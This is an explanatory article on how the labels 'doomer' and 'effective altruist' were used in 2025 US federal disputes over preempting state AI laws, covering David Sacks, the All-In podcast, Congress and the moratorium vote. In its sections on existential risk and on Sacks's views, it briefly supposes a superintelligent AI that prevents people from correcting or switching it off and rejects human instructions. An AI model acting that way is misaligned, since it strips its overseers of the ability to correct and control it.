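# "Doomer" and "effective altruist" as labels in US federal AI policy debates, 2025

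## The 2025 federal disputes over AI law and who took part

In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, and a number of his allies called people who favoured regulating AI "doomers" and "effective altruists". "Doomer" ordinarily means someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy or disempower humanity, and the term is usually hostile. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, and some of its donors fund work on that danger. Both labels came up repeatedly in the debate over whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws.

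Congress had passed no broad law on AI, but states had already begun to regulate it. Alvarez (2025) gives examples in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Colorado and California had passed accountability laws, Minnesota and Texas had banned political deepfakes close to an election, and Utah had extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Most of these laws do not concern human extinction, though a 2025 California law on the most advanced models addresses catastrophic risks.

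AI companies and the administration called the result a patchwork and complained about the cost of obeying many different laws. Alvarez grants that the complaint may have some merit for small firms, but argues that large ones can afford to comply and mainly want less scrutiny. She wrote for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the federal ban, so her claim about motives should be treated with some caution. Her account of the successive drafts is more useful.

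### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good. It took shape around 2010 at Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord urged people to give a share of their income to the charities that achieved the most per dollar. The standard example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Other members work on the treatment of farm animals or on catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, connects this interest in catastrophes with longtermism, which she describes as the idea that preventing existential risks should take priority over short-term causes.

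An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are candidates. The argument for including AI is roughly that developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully check what goals the training has produced. A weak system with the wrong goals does limited harm, because people can correct it or switch it off. A system that surpassed people at planning, hacking and persuasion might prevent them from doing either, and they would not get a second attempt. A separate worry is that somebody could use a capable system to build a biological weapon.

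Donors who fund speculative work on extinction risk rather than malaria nets, which have a measured effect, usually justify the choice by expected value. About eight billion people are alive, so a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. The argument therefore does not strictly need longtermism, though longtermism makes the number far bigger. EA donors also look for neglected problems, reasoning that an extra dollar goes further where few others are spending.

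Critics tend to dispute the first factor, the 0.1. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so that number is a guess, and multiplying it by eight billion gives another guess. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that "even AI developers" put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. That is some evidence that donors are not the only people with this fear, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

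Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of this work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its spokesperson gave Roytburg a milder rationale than the multiplication above, saying that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses "some unprecedented risks", which thoughtful nonpartisan work can help to manage. EA organisations disagree about regulation. Some press for heavy rules or a pause in building new models, while Roytburg describes Open Philanthropy as taking a more technical approach and funding research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People can also share the worry without belonging to the movement. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with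 pandemics and nuclear war.

Two episodes made "effective altruist" usable as an insult. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, leaving customers unable to withdraw billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest benefactors and had said he was making money to give it away. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organisations. The board did not give AI risk as its reason, but many people in Silicon Valley saw the dismissal as an attempt by ideologues to wreck a successful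 company. By 2025, the phrase could remind them of Bankman-Fried's fraud and the failed attempt to remove Altman much more readily than of the movement's charitable work, such as funding malaria nets.

### Preemption and three routes to it

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's supremacy clause, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, through a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find implied preemption, for example when nobody could obey both laws at once.

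Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Alvarez's model is the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum federal standards and can let states keep the authority to set stricter ones. Supporters of AI preemption prefer to cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access.

In this dispute, a moratorium was a proposal to bar or penalise the enforcement of most state AI laws for up to ten years. Alvarez distinguishes this from preemption proper because a moratorium only pauses state authority and need not put any federal rule in its place. The distinction is less sharp than she suggests, since a federal ban on enforcing state law displaces that law for as long as it lasts. The two do differ in how long they shut the states out and whether they give the public federal protections in exchange, which the 2025 moratorium did not.

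Its sponsors first tried to pass it through budget reconciliation. A reconciliation bill deals with taxes and spending, and the Senate can pass one by a simple majority because limits on debate prevent a filibuster. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they needed no Democratic votes. But the bill had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that has no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on such objections, and overriding one takes 60 votes.

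A ban on state AI laws does not obviously spend or raise money, so its Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, attached it to federal broadband grants under the BEAD programme. According to Alvarez, Cruz's first text mentioned the grants only in passing and would have bound every state whether or not it took new money. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the funds. On paper, this changed the ban's legal force considerably, because a state can avoid a funding condition by refusing the funds. Alvarez contends that the revised wording still amounted to a blanket ban, and that it probably put at risk a state's share of the whole $42.5 billion programme rather than of the $500 million that the bill added.

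The second vehicle was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, which makes it attractive to anyone with an unrelated provision that might not pass alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so drafters could have written permanent preemption explicitly, with the full force of a federal statute, instead of relying on broadband funding. But the NDAA, like most bills, needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so supporters had to win over Democrats as well as keep Republicans together.

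An executive order needs no votes, but it has by far the least legal force of the three. A president can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, and an agency can displace state law only within powers that Congress has already given it. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* overstates the effect of Trump's December 2025 order by describing it as "preempting state-level rules". DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that Trump told agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, and to work towards a light federal framework. No state law lost its force on the day he signed, though DLA Piper thought the threat might lead some state officials to shelve bills or hold back from enforcing existing laws. A later president can also revoke an order with a signature,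 as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

### The officials and the senators

Three members of the White House staff mattered most in these disputes. David Sacks, whose formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, is a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive who co-founded the firm Craft Ventures. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reports that he raised money for Trump's campaign among technology donors and was close to JD Vance. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject. Michael Kratsios was Trump's assistant for science and technology and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* recounts that he held technology posts in the first Trump administration and then worked at the San Francisco firm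 Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, advised on AI and helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would leave at the end of June 2026 to start an institution for AI policy.

Much of the dispute took place within the Republican Party. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led the Senate effort for a moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year compromise with him and then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of those companies, opposed the moratorium.

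### When Sacks left the czar's post

Sacks stopped being AI and crypto czar in March 2026. On 26 March he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in any twelve months, but the limit counts only days worked, so his appointment, announced in December 2024, could last more than a year. An administration official confirmed his departure the same day, according to Mitchell (2026), *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

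The conflicting date for his departure, May, comes from a background sentence in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, a September 2026 interview that gives no details of any event that month. The confusion may come from the Fox Business report, in which an unnamed senior adviser to the president said in March that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar" and would keep his duties. Sacks may have continued some of the work. Still, his own statement and a same-day confirmation are stronger evidence than one unexplained date published six months later.

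Sacks remained co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of outside experts that makes recommendations but cannot set policy. This was largely the same job as before, although some reports in March 2026 treated it as new. The order of 23 January 2025 that set up the council had already made the AI and crypto adviser a co-chair, according to the summary in Gilbert (2025), *Trump's 2025 Executive Orders*. The membership was new in March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists thirteen appointees, nearly all of them current or former heads of technology companies, including the investor Marc Andreessen. Sacks was still co-chair in September. On 4 October Trump gave the czar's role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*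 (2026) reports.

### Timeline, January to December 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 23 January | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI safety, then signs his own on removing barriers to AI development. |
| 13 May | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule, Biden's January limit on exports of advanced AI chips and model weights. |
| 22 May | The House passes the budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. |
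| 1 July | The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium. |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |
| 10 September | Cruz releases a legislative framework for AI and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies seek relief from federal rules. |
| Early November | Sacks posts on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". |
| 17–18 November | News breaks that House Republican leaders may add preemption to the NDAA; Trump backs the push the next day. |
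| 20 November | A draft executive order against state AI laws leaks. |
| Early December | Congressional negotiators leave preemption out of the NDAA. |
| 11 December | Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws. |

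## What "doomer" and "effective altruist" meant in these disputes

In 2025 people applied these labels to at least four kinds of opponent: those who feared that AI would cause a catastrophe, those who belonged to the effective altruist donor network or lived on its grants, those who favoured AI regulation or controls on chip exports, and those who were gloomy about AI for any reason, most often because of jobs. A person can fit all four descriptions, but many people fit only one, and calling them doomers suggests that the others apply too, without any argument.

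### The four senses

In its narrowest sense, "doomer" means someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. An essay in the magazine Palladium uses the word this way, although its author thinks the doomers' political strategy is hopeless. Opponents coined the name, and many of the people it describes find it offensive. They used to call their work "AI safety", and later "AI alignment", but people worried about less severe harms adopted both terms. The essay distinguishes doomers from campaigners against biased chatbots, Hollywood unions protecting their members' work, and people who simply dislike machine-made "slop".

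That still leaves open how much fear makes someone a doomer, and what a doomer must want done. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira interviewed Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who worried about AI doom in 2016 but has since changed his mind. Korman now expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to react before anything irreversible happens. He has written that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed", but he still supports work on AI safety.

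The people who fear an AI catastrophe overlap considerably with the effective altruist network. Palladium traces the fear's growth to effective altruists and to the rationalists, an online community interested in better reasoning. But Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, also shares the fear, and his authority on the subject did not depend on a grant. A charity worker who hands out malaria nets with effective altruist funding may have no view on AI.

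Support for regulation is an even looser test. A Minnesota legislator who voted to ban political deepfakes favours regulating AI but may never have thought about extinction. The administration could also attack supporters of regulation without using any label. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That column's headline, from 2026, extends "doomer" to the administration itself, because a new AI model had led officials to reconsider.

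In its loosest sense, "doomer" means someone pessimistic about AI, and journalists have helped to spread this usage. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, described a "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity. The article also reports Sacks's remarks at Davos that January, but the phrase it quotes from him is "fit of pessimism", not "doomer mindset". He connected that pessimism with Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data centre construction. Sacks also cited a Stanford survey in which only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI more beneficial than harmful, against 83 per cent of Chinese respondents. If everyone outside that 39 per cent is a doomer, the word covers most Americans, and a listener can infer almost nothing from it about a person's ties to donors or views on extinction.

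### The All-In episode of 31 May 2025

Sacks joined all of these senses in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel* (2025), an episode of All-In, the podcast he presents with fellow investors Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg and Chamath Palihapitiya. It came out nine days after the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. A machine transcript numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but the hosts address one another often enough to tell them apart. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks from Freedom Bunker, also attributes several of the opening lines to him. Palihapitiya, not Sacks, spoke two of the episode's harsher lines. He suggested that safety warnings from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tended to coincide with its fundraising, and he called current AI "an exceptionally good autocomplete".

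Calacanis opened with a very loose definition of AI doomerism, describing it as basically people who were concerned, "rightfully so", that AI could have significant impacts on the world. His example was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just warned of mass job losses.

Sacks agreed that some concerns were legitimate, including a superintelligence (a system that far outperforms people at almost everything) beyond human control. But he objected to the exaggeration, and said nobody could know that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years. Amodei's forecast was somewhat milder. He had said AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. That was still a bold forecast, and Sacks's complaint about false precision still applies to it.

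He then argued that the exaggeration served an agenda, and built the case in four steps.

He began with money. Dustin Moskovitz financed Open Philanthropy, which in turn financed many organisations that Sacks called "different fronts" for one ideology. (Calacanis had just introduced an article that put the total at $1.6 billion.)

Sacks then said these people aimed for "global AI governance". He said a quick search for "global compute governance" would show that they wanted regulation of computing resources, safety rules, international agreements, and ethical and social considerations written into policy. Compute governance is the idea that authorities can supervise AI by supervising the specialised chips it runs on, which are easier to count and track than software.

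Sacks then matched this list to the Biden administration's actions: issuing a long executive order on AI, writing the diffusion rule on chip exports, founding an AI Safety Institute and encouraging international summits. He said the order contained requirements on diversity, equity and inclusion and "led to woke AI", by which he meant products with left-wing values built in. His example was Google's image generator, which in early 2024 depicted George Washington as a Black man.

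Finally, Anthropic had personal ties to the Biden administration and to effective altruism. Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks called probably the most powerful AI official on Biden's staff, had gone to work at Anthropic, as had Elizabeth Kelly, the Safety Institute's first director. Holden Karnofsky, who had built up Open Philanthropy, was married to Amodei's sister, an Anthropic co-founder. Sacks concluded that effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic formed "a very tightly wound network".

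Much of the personnel evidence is sound. Sacks said Karnofsky was still handing out Open Philanthropy's grants, but Karnofsky had since left and joined Anthropic, which if anything strengthens the link between the two organisations.

The "woke AI" step in the argument is much weaker. Biden's order asked agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, but it did not address how Google's image generator should depict George Washington. Nobody on the programme offered evidence that the order had caused Google's images or that effective altruist donors had wanted them. "Global" also needs some care. The diffusion rule affected buyers worldwide, but it left licensing to the US Commerce Department, so control over American exports stayed with the US government rather than passing to an international body.

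Sacks said he wanted to expose the ideology because he thought many Republicans did not realise where it came from or who paid for it. He called the people behind it "Trump haters" who needed to be "Loomered", apparently a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who had pressed Trump to dismiss officials she considered disloyal. So he was using the label at least partly to tell Republicans whom they should not trust.

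About thirteen minutes later, the hosts were discussing employment, and Sacks applied the term to that too. He called "doomerism" about jobs premature and said it was no coincidence that a "hardcore ideological element" was funding it. When Calacanis linked 6,000 job cuts at Microsoft to AI, Sacks told him that people were using every layoff to feed "this doomer story".

But Calacanis maintained that AI was already making both junior staff and middle managers less necessary. Palihapitiya disagreed about the managers, but thought companies were hiring fewer graduates because existing staff could do more with AI tools. Neither man is considered an effective altruist, but at least Calacanis, who was presenting the programme, would count as a doomer if the label applies to anyone who expects AI to eliminate jobs.

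Friedberg, who expected AI to create far more work than it destroyed, argued that the complaint about scare stories also applied to Sacks, because the talk of an AI race between nations was a false narrative too. Sacks replied that the race had no finish line but was real, because neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage.

### Barack Obama and the job-loss articles

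On 30 May, the day before the episode came out, Barack Obama posted articles about AI and employment on X. He wrote that they described the "rapidly accelerating impact" AI would have on jobs, the economy and how people live (The News Daily 11, 2025). One article, about recent graduates who could not find work, also reported Amodei's warning. Obama called in general terms for public discussion of how to maximise the technology's benefits and limit its harms.

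Sacks told Republicans that the post was "not an accident" but "part of an influence operation". He wrote that "Effective Altruist" billionaires who wanted global AI governance had organised the operation. He accepted that it was fine to be concerned about such a powerful technology, but warned that people who repeated the claims uncritically might be falling for an astroturfed campaign, one that paid organisers disguise as a popular movement. He did not make clear whether he thought Obama was knowingly taking part or had been fooled, though "not an accident" suggests the former.

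Obama's record makes the accusation hard to believe. In 2017 he warned that driverless vehicles could put three or four million Americans who drove for a living out of work, and he wanted society to spread the remaining work more evenly (Kowitt, 2017). In April 2025, weeks before the disputed post, he told an audience at Hamilton College that advanced models already coded better than 60 or 70 per cent of programmers, according to Kos-Mag's *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025). Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also expected AI to disrupt employment.

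Some evidence supports Sacks. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* summarises an interview from November 2023 in which Obama said that AI might require "cross-border frameworks and standards and norms". This is a preference for international governance, an aim he shared with some of the people Sacks disliked, but it doesn't show that they had recruited him. Obama was worried about jobs before ChatGPT was released, and he could also have found the articles by reading the news.

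Other politicians worried about job losses but showed no interest in human extinction. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona thought millions of people might lose their jobs, and in September 2025 he proposed a trust fund that technology companies would pay for, as Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports. He wanted the money to go to things like retraining, and nothing in the plan would stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

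### China hawks and chip controls

In Washington, a "China hawk" is someone who wants a tough policy towards Beijing. Many favour export controls, because advanced AI needs advanced chips and American firms design the best ones. In the May episode, Sacks claimed that some of these hawks were impostors.

Sacks argued, roughly, that the Gulf states wanted American chips and had money to build data centres, but the Biden administration had pushed them towards China by restricting their access. Anyone whose main concern was to beat China would want the Gulf on the American side, he reasoned, so the people who wrote the restrictions must have had another motive. He said it was the effective altruists' fear of letting computing power spread. He thought they were now calling themselves China hawks because their real reasons would get nowhere with the Trump administration.

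The argument fails because a sincere China hawk could have supported the restrictions. Chips in a Gulf data centre might end up in Chinese hands, or Chinese companies might rent them remotely. Sacks may be right that losing the Gulf as a customer is the greater danger, but that would show only that his opponents chose a bad way to compete with China, not that they had a secret motive.

He repeated the charge on X in June, listing what "AI Doomers" had supposedly got wrong before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. He wrote that they had claimed the United States was years ahead, that China's leaders did not care much about AI and would put stability first, and that China would slow down if America did. DeepSeek's success could not refute the last claim, because America had not slowed down.

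Some people in the doomers' own circles did think they had misjudged China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post addressed to the rationalist community, treats this as a failure of rationality. But one of the writers it criticised replied that he had never denied that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. He had said only that a 793-page report gave no evidence of such a race. That is a more careful claim than the one in Sacks's list, though careless readers could easily have mistaken it for the stronger one.

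In 2025 Sacks accused doomers of pretending to be tough on China. By 2026 opponents of regulation were using China differently, and the newsletter Nonzero complained of a campaign that smeared supporters of regulation as unpatriotic. The two accusations could both be true of the same person, but they don't fit together easily.

### Anthropic, and Sacks himself

Anthropic fits parts of all four descriptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophe and unemployment, and the company had close personal ties to Open Philanthropy and supported some regulation. But it also built some of the world's most capable models. In 2025 Amodei was not asking for a pause, and he argued openly that America had to stay ahead of China. Many people who feared extinction thought the company had compromised its principles.

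The hosts offered two explanations for Anthropic's warnings. Palihapitiya thought they were a clever way to raise money, which would mean that Anthropic advertised doomer views it didn't hold. Sacks, according to the transcript, replied that its people "believe it all the time", though the timing of the press releases might have something to do with fundraising. Calacanis suggested that cynics were using sincere believers, which is possible but would require evidence of who the cynics are. Amodei's position later changed, and in September 2026 he urged companies to pace their development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. That makes him easier to class with the people who want restraint, but it does not show that he secretly wanted a slowdown sixteen months earlier.

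Sacks is hard to classify because he has repeatedly voiced fears about advanced AI himself. In 2024 he wrote that AI was a wonderful tool but that AGI was "a potential successor species", and that he found it unsettling that OpenAI had made building it an explicit mission. In the May 2025 episode he put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence above zero and said, "I think about that all the time". Freedom Bunker later quoted him on his "biggest worry", that a company would train a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the fear of AI had become a panic, but also said of its developers, "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

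Sacks is a doomer if the word covers anybody who takes the danger seriously, but not if it requires a high estimate of the risk or a wish to slow development. In the episode he guessed that China had perhaps a 30 per cent chance of winning the AI race, and thought an existential catastrophe much less likely. He added that the Biden-era rules would not have prevented one, and that he would be "all ears" when somebody knew how to. This is a reasonable position to argue about, but comparing the probabilities cannot settle it, because human extinction would be much worse than Chinese leadership in AI, and a smaller chance of it could still deserve more attention.

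Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates Sacks's most precise definition to 9 August 2025. In a post reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he tied "Doomer narratives" to a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He thought events had proved this wrong. Sacks himself would not be a doomer by this definition, since someone can fear a successor species without expecting it to arrive suddenly. But Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reported that he also dismissed predictions of mass job loss as overhyped in the same post, so even here he discussed superintelligence and job loss together.

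### Mowshowitz's objection and the best reply to it

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who himself fears that AI could cause human extinction, responded to the May episode within days. He mainly objected that the hosts used "doomers" for several separate groups: people worried about unemployment, people worried about extinction, supporters of chip controls and former Biden officials. He thought the hosts were either confusing these groups or deliberately lumping them together to attack them. He also pointed out that they discussed the budget bill without mentioning its moratorium on state AI laws.

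Mowshowitz's best evidence is that the groups want different things. Sacks would certainly call him a doomer, yet the two agreed that the government should wait before taking major action on AI unemployment. Mowshowitz's reason was that the government can respond after the jobs have gone, which it could not do after an extinction. The Palladium article also supports his distinction, since it opposes the doomers and still separates them from AI's other critics.

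Mowshowitz is less convincing when he suggests that the hosts may have confused different fears. At one point he wondered whether they thought "existential risk" *meant* the effect on jobs. Sacks plainly did not, since he defined it on air as a superintelligence beyond human control. He also listed bioweapons, superintelligence and job loss as separate scares that the same people had promoted one after another. His claim about who was behind the fears could be wrong, but showing that the fears are different does not refute it.

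That claim is also the best reply to Mowshowitz. Members of a political coalition do not need to share a belief. A rule that slows AI development to protect jobs also gives people who fear extinction the slowdown they want, so an official who wants to defeat the rule has some reason to treat its supporters as a bloc. Palladium names several organisations that lobby for regulation, including the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and adds that some doomers favour alliances of convenience with AI's other opponents. Sacks raised the common funders again in November 2025 in his post on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few effective altruist donors.

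The reply works fairly well for organisations that took the money and lobbied for the rules, but badly for Obama, Kelly and a hawk who has never applied for a grant. People can share an opponent, or even support the same law, without anyone organising them as a group.

Grant records could settle a good part of the disagreement. An investigator could check whether each group that opposed the moratorium or supported the diffusion rule had taken effective altruist money, and whether it held its position before the money arrived. Sacks would have a strong case if most of the groups had changed their views after a grant, or if private messages showed donors choosing the targets and the wording. If most had no such funding, or had said the same things for years, Mowshowitz would be right that the word obscured more than it explained. Staff moves are weaker evidence, because AI policy is a small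 profession and Anthropic had also hired Republicans.

Views on domestic data centres help distinguish China hawks from people who mainly feared the spread of computing power. Both groups would want strict controls abroad, but hawks would want rapid construction at home, while the others would want limits on data centres in Texas as well as Abu Dhabi. By this test, Amodei looks like a hawk in 2025, whatever his other views. Sacks did not apply the test to any of the people he accused of rebranding.

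The table gives the main uses discussed here. The last two are from 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Target | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Calacanis | 31 May 2025 (release) | People concerned about AI's effects, with Amodei as the example | Pessimist about AI |
| David Sacks | 31 May 2025 (release) | Open Philanthropy, its grantees, Anthropic and former Biden officials | Donor network; supporter of regulation or chip controls |
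| David Sacks | 31 May 2025 (release) | People who blamed AI for layoffs or predicted mass job losses | Pessimist about jobs, whom he tied to the donor network |
| David Sacks | Shortly after 30 May 2025 | Barack Obama | Pessimist about jobs, whom he tied to the donor network |
| David Sacks | June 2025 | Supporters of chip controls who called themselves China hawks | Supporter of chip controls, whom he accused of hiding a fear of catastrophe |
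| David Sacks | 9 August 2025 | Forecasters of a rapid take-off | Fear of catastrophe, with job losses added |
| David Sacks | Early November 2025 | Effective altruist donors and the groups they fund | Donor network |
| Bove, describing Sacks's views | 22 January 2026 | People who think unconstrained AI will do more harm than good | Pessimist about AI |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | September 2026 | Effective altruists, whom he blamed for panic over AI | Donor network and fear of catastrophe, treated as one |

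## The labels in Congress during the moratorium fight, May to July 2025

Sacks attacked doomers and effective altruists on a podcast and on X, but Congress would decide whether the moratorium passed. Its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, used other insults. He used neither label in his opening statement at a hearing on 8 May, in a combative interview in late June or in prepared remarks on AI policy in September. No member of the House said either one aloud at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on preemption that month. Cruz could therefore argue for the moratorium at length without the labels, though he or others in Congress may have used them elsewhere, such as on podcasts or social media.

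### The House text

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the ban in May as part of the budget bill. He argued that Congress had to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, according to The Markup (2025). The Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI legislation, counted nearly 600 draft bills on AI in 45 states that year. Most draft bills never pass, so this count is a poor measure of the existing burden on companies, but it helps explain why they worried about the next few years.

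Section 43201 of the bill would have banned states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exception was for laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have enforced a law requiring chatbot companies to test their products for safety. A bipartisan group from the California Legislature (2025) objected to the ban in a letter of 20 May to House leaders of both parties.

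The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it but said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no had she known. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, later said he had been "flabbergasted" when it passed the House and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

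Obernolte said the moratorium had been meant to let the federal government go first. Congress would decide which matters belonged to interstate commerce, and states could then legislate on the rest. That division is reasonable, but the House text stopped the states at once and left a later Congress to decide which matters were federal.

### The Senate version and the compromise

The House ban was vulnerable under the Byrd rule. On 3 June, one opponent told the Senate that the "backdoor AI moratorium" would face a point of order if it stayed in the bill (Congressional Record, 2025). By late June, Cruz's text instead offered states a share of a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund if they gave up regulating AI for ten years.

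Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's own state, had just signed a broad AI law, which would probably have cost Texas its share of the money, according to The Texas Tribune. John Cornyn, the state's other Republican senator, was concerned about what would happen to the law but was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, shared Alvarez's fear that the wording put the whole broadband programme at risk, not just the new fund.

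The parliamentarian advised that Cruz's text complied with the Byrd rule. "The issue is settled," Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The advice settled only the procedural question. Opponents could still offer an amendment to remove the moratorium, and it would need only a simple majority to pass.

The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, the amendment would have 51 votes. If Blackburn changed sides, the Senate would split 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count leaves out other doubtful Republicans, including Cornyn, but it partly explains why Cruz negotiated with Blackburn.

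They announced a deal on 29 June. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Any law that makes a company protect children from its chatbot burdens the chatbot to some degree, and critics expected companies to argue in court that the burden was undue. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

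The Senate deleted the moratorium early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz voted against his own proposal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later called the result "a spectacular rejection". The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Some of the 99 had been ready to accept it two days earlier, but after the deal collapsed they had little to gain from voting for a measure that was about to fail. Few Republicans opposed it while it still had a chance, and their number is a better measure of how divided the senators were.

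### What Cruz called his opponents

At the hearing on 8 May, Cruz asked whether the United States would trust entrepreneurs or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he also attacks "paternalism" and compares government guidance documents to "something out of Orwell". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he called standards a "code word for regulation".

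Cruz's main evidence was the light regulation that Congress chose for the internet in the 1990s, including the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one was now more than 50 per cent larger. He credited nearly all of the difference to technology and shale. Drilling for shale oil and gas has nothing to do with internet regulation, so the comparison cannot show how much the light rules contributed.

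Cruz mostly accused people of bad judgement. He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported the kind of regulation he disliked, but he did not say anyone had paid them to. His first witness, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the doomers' central fear. Altman told the committee he was "very inspired" by what Cruz had said. Signing the statement evidently did not prevent him from getting on well with the senator who most wanted to stop the states from regulating AI.

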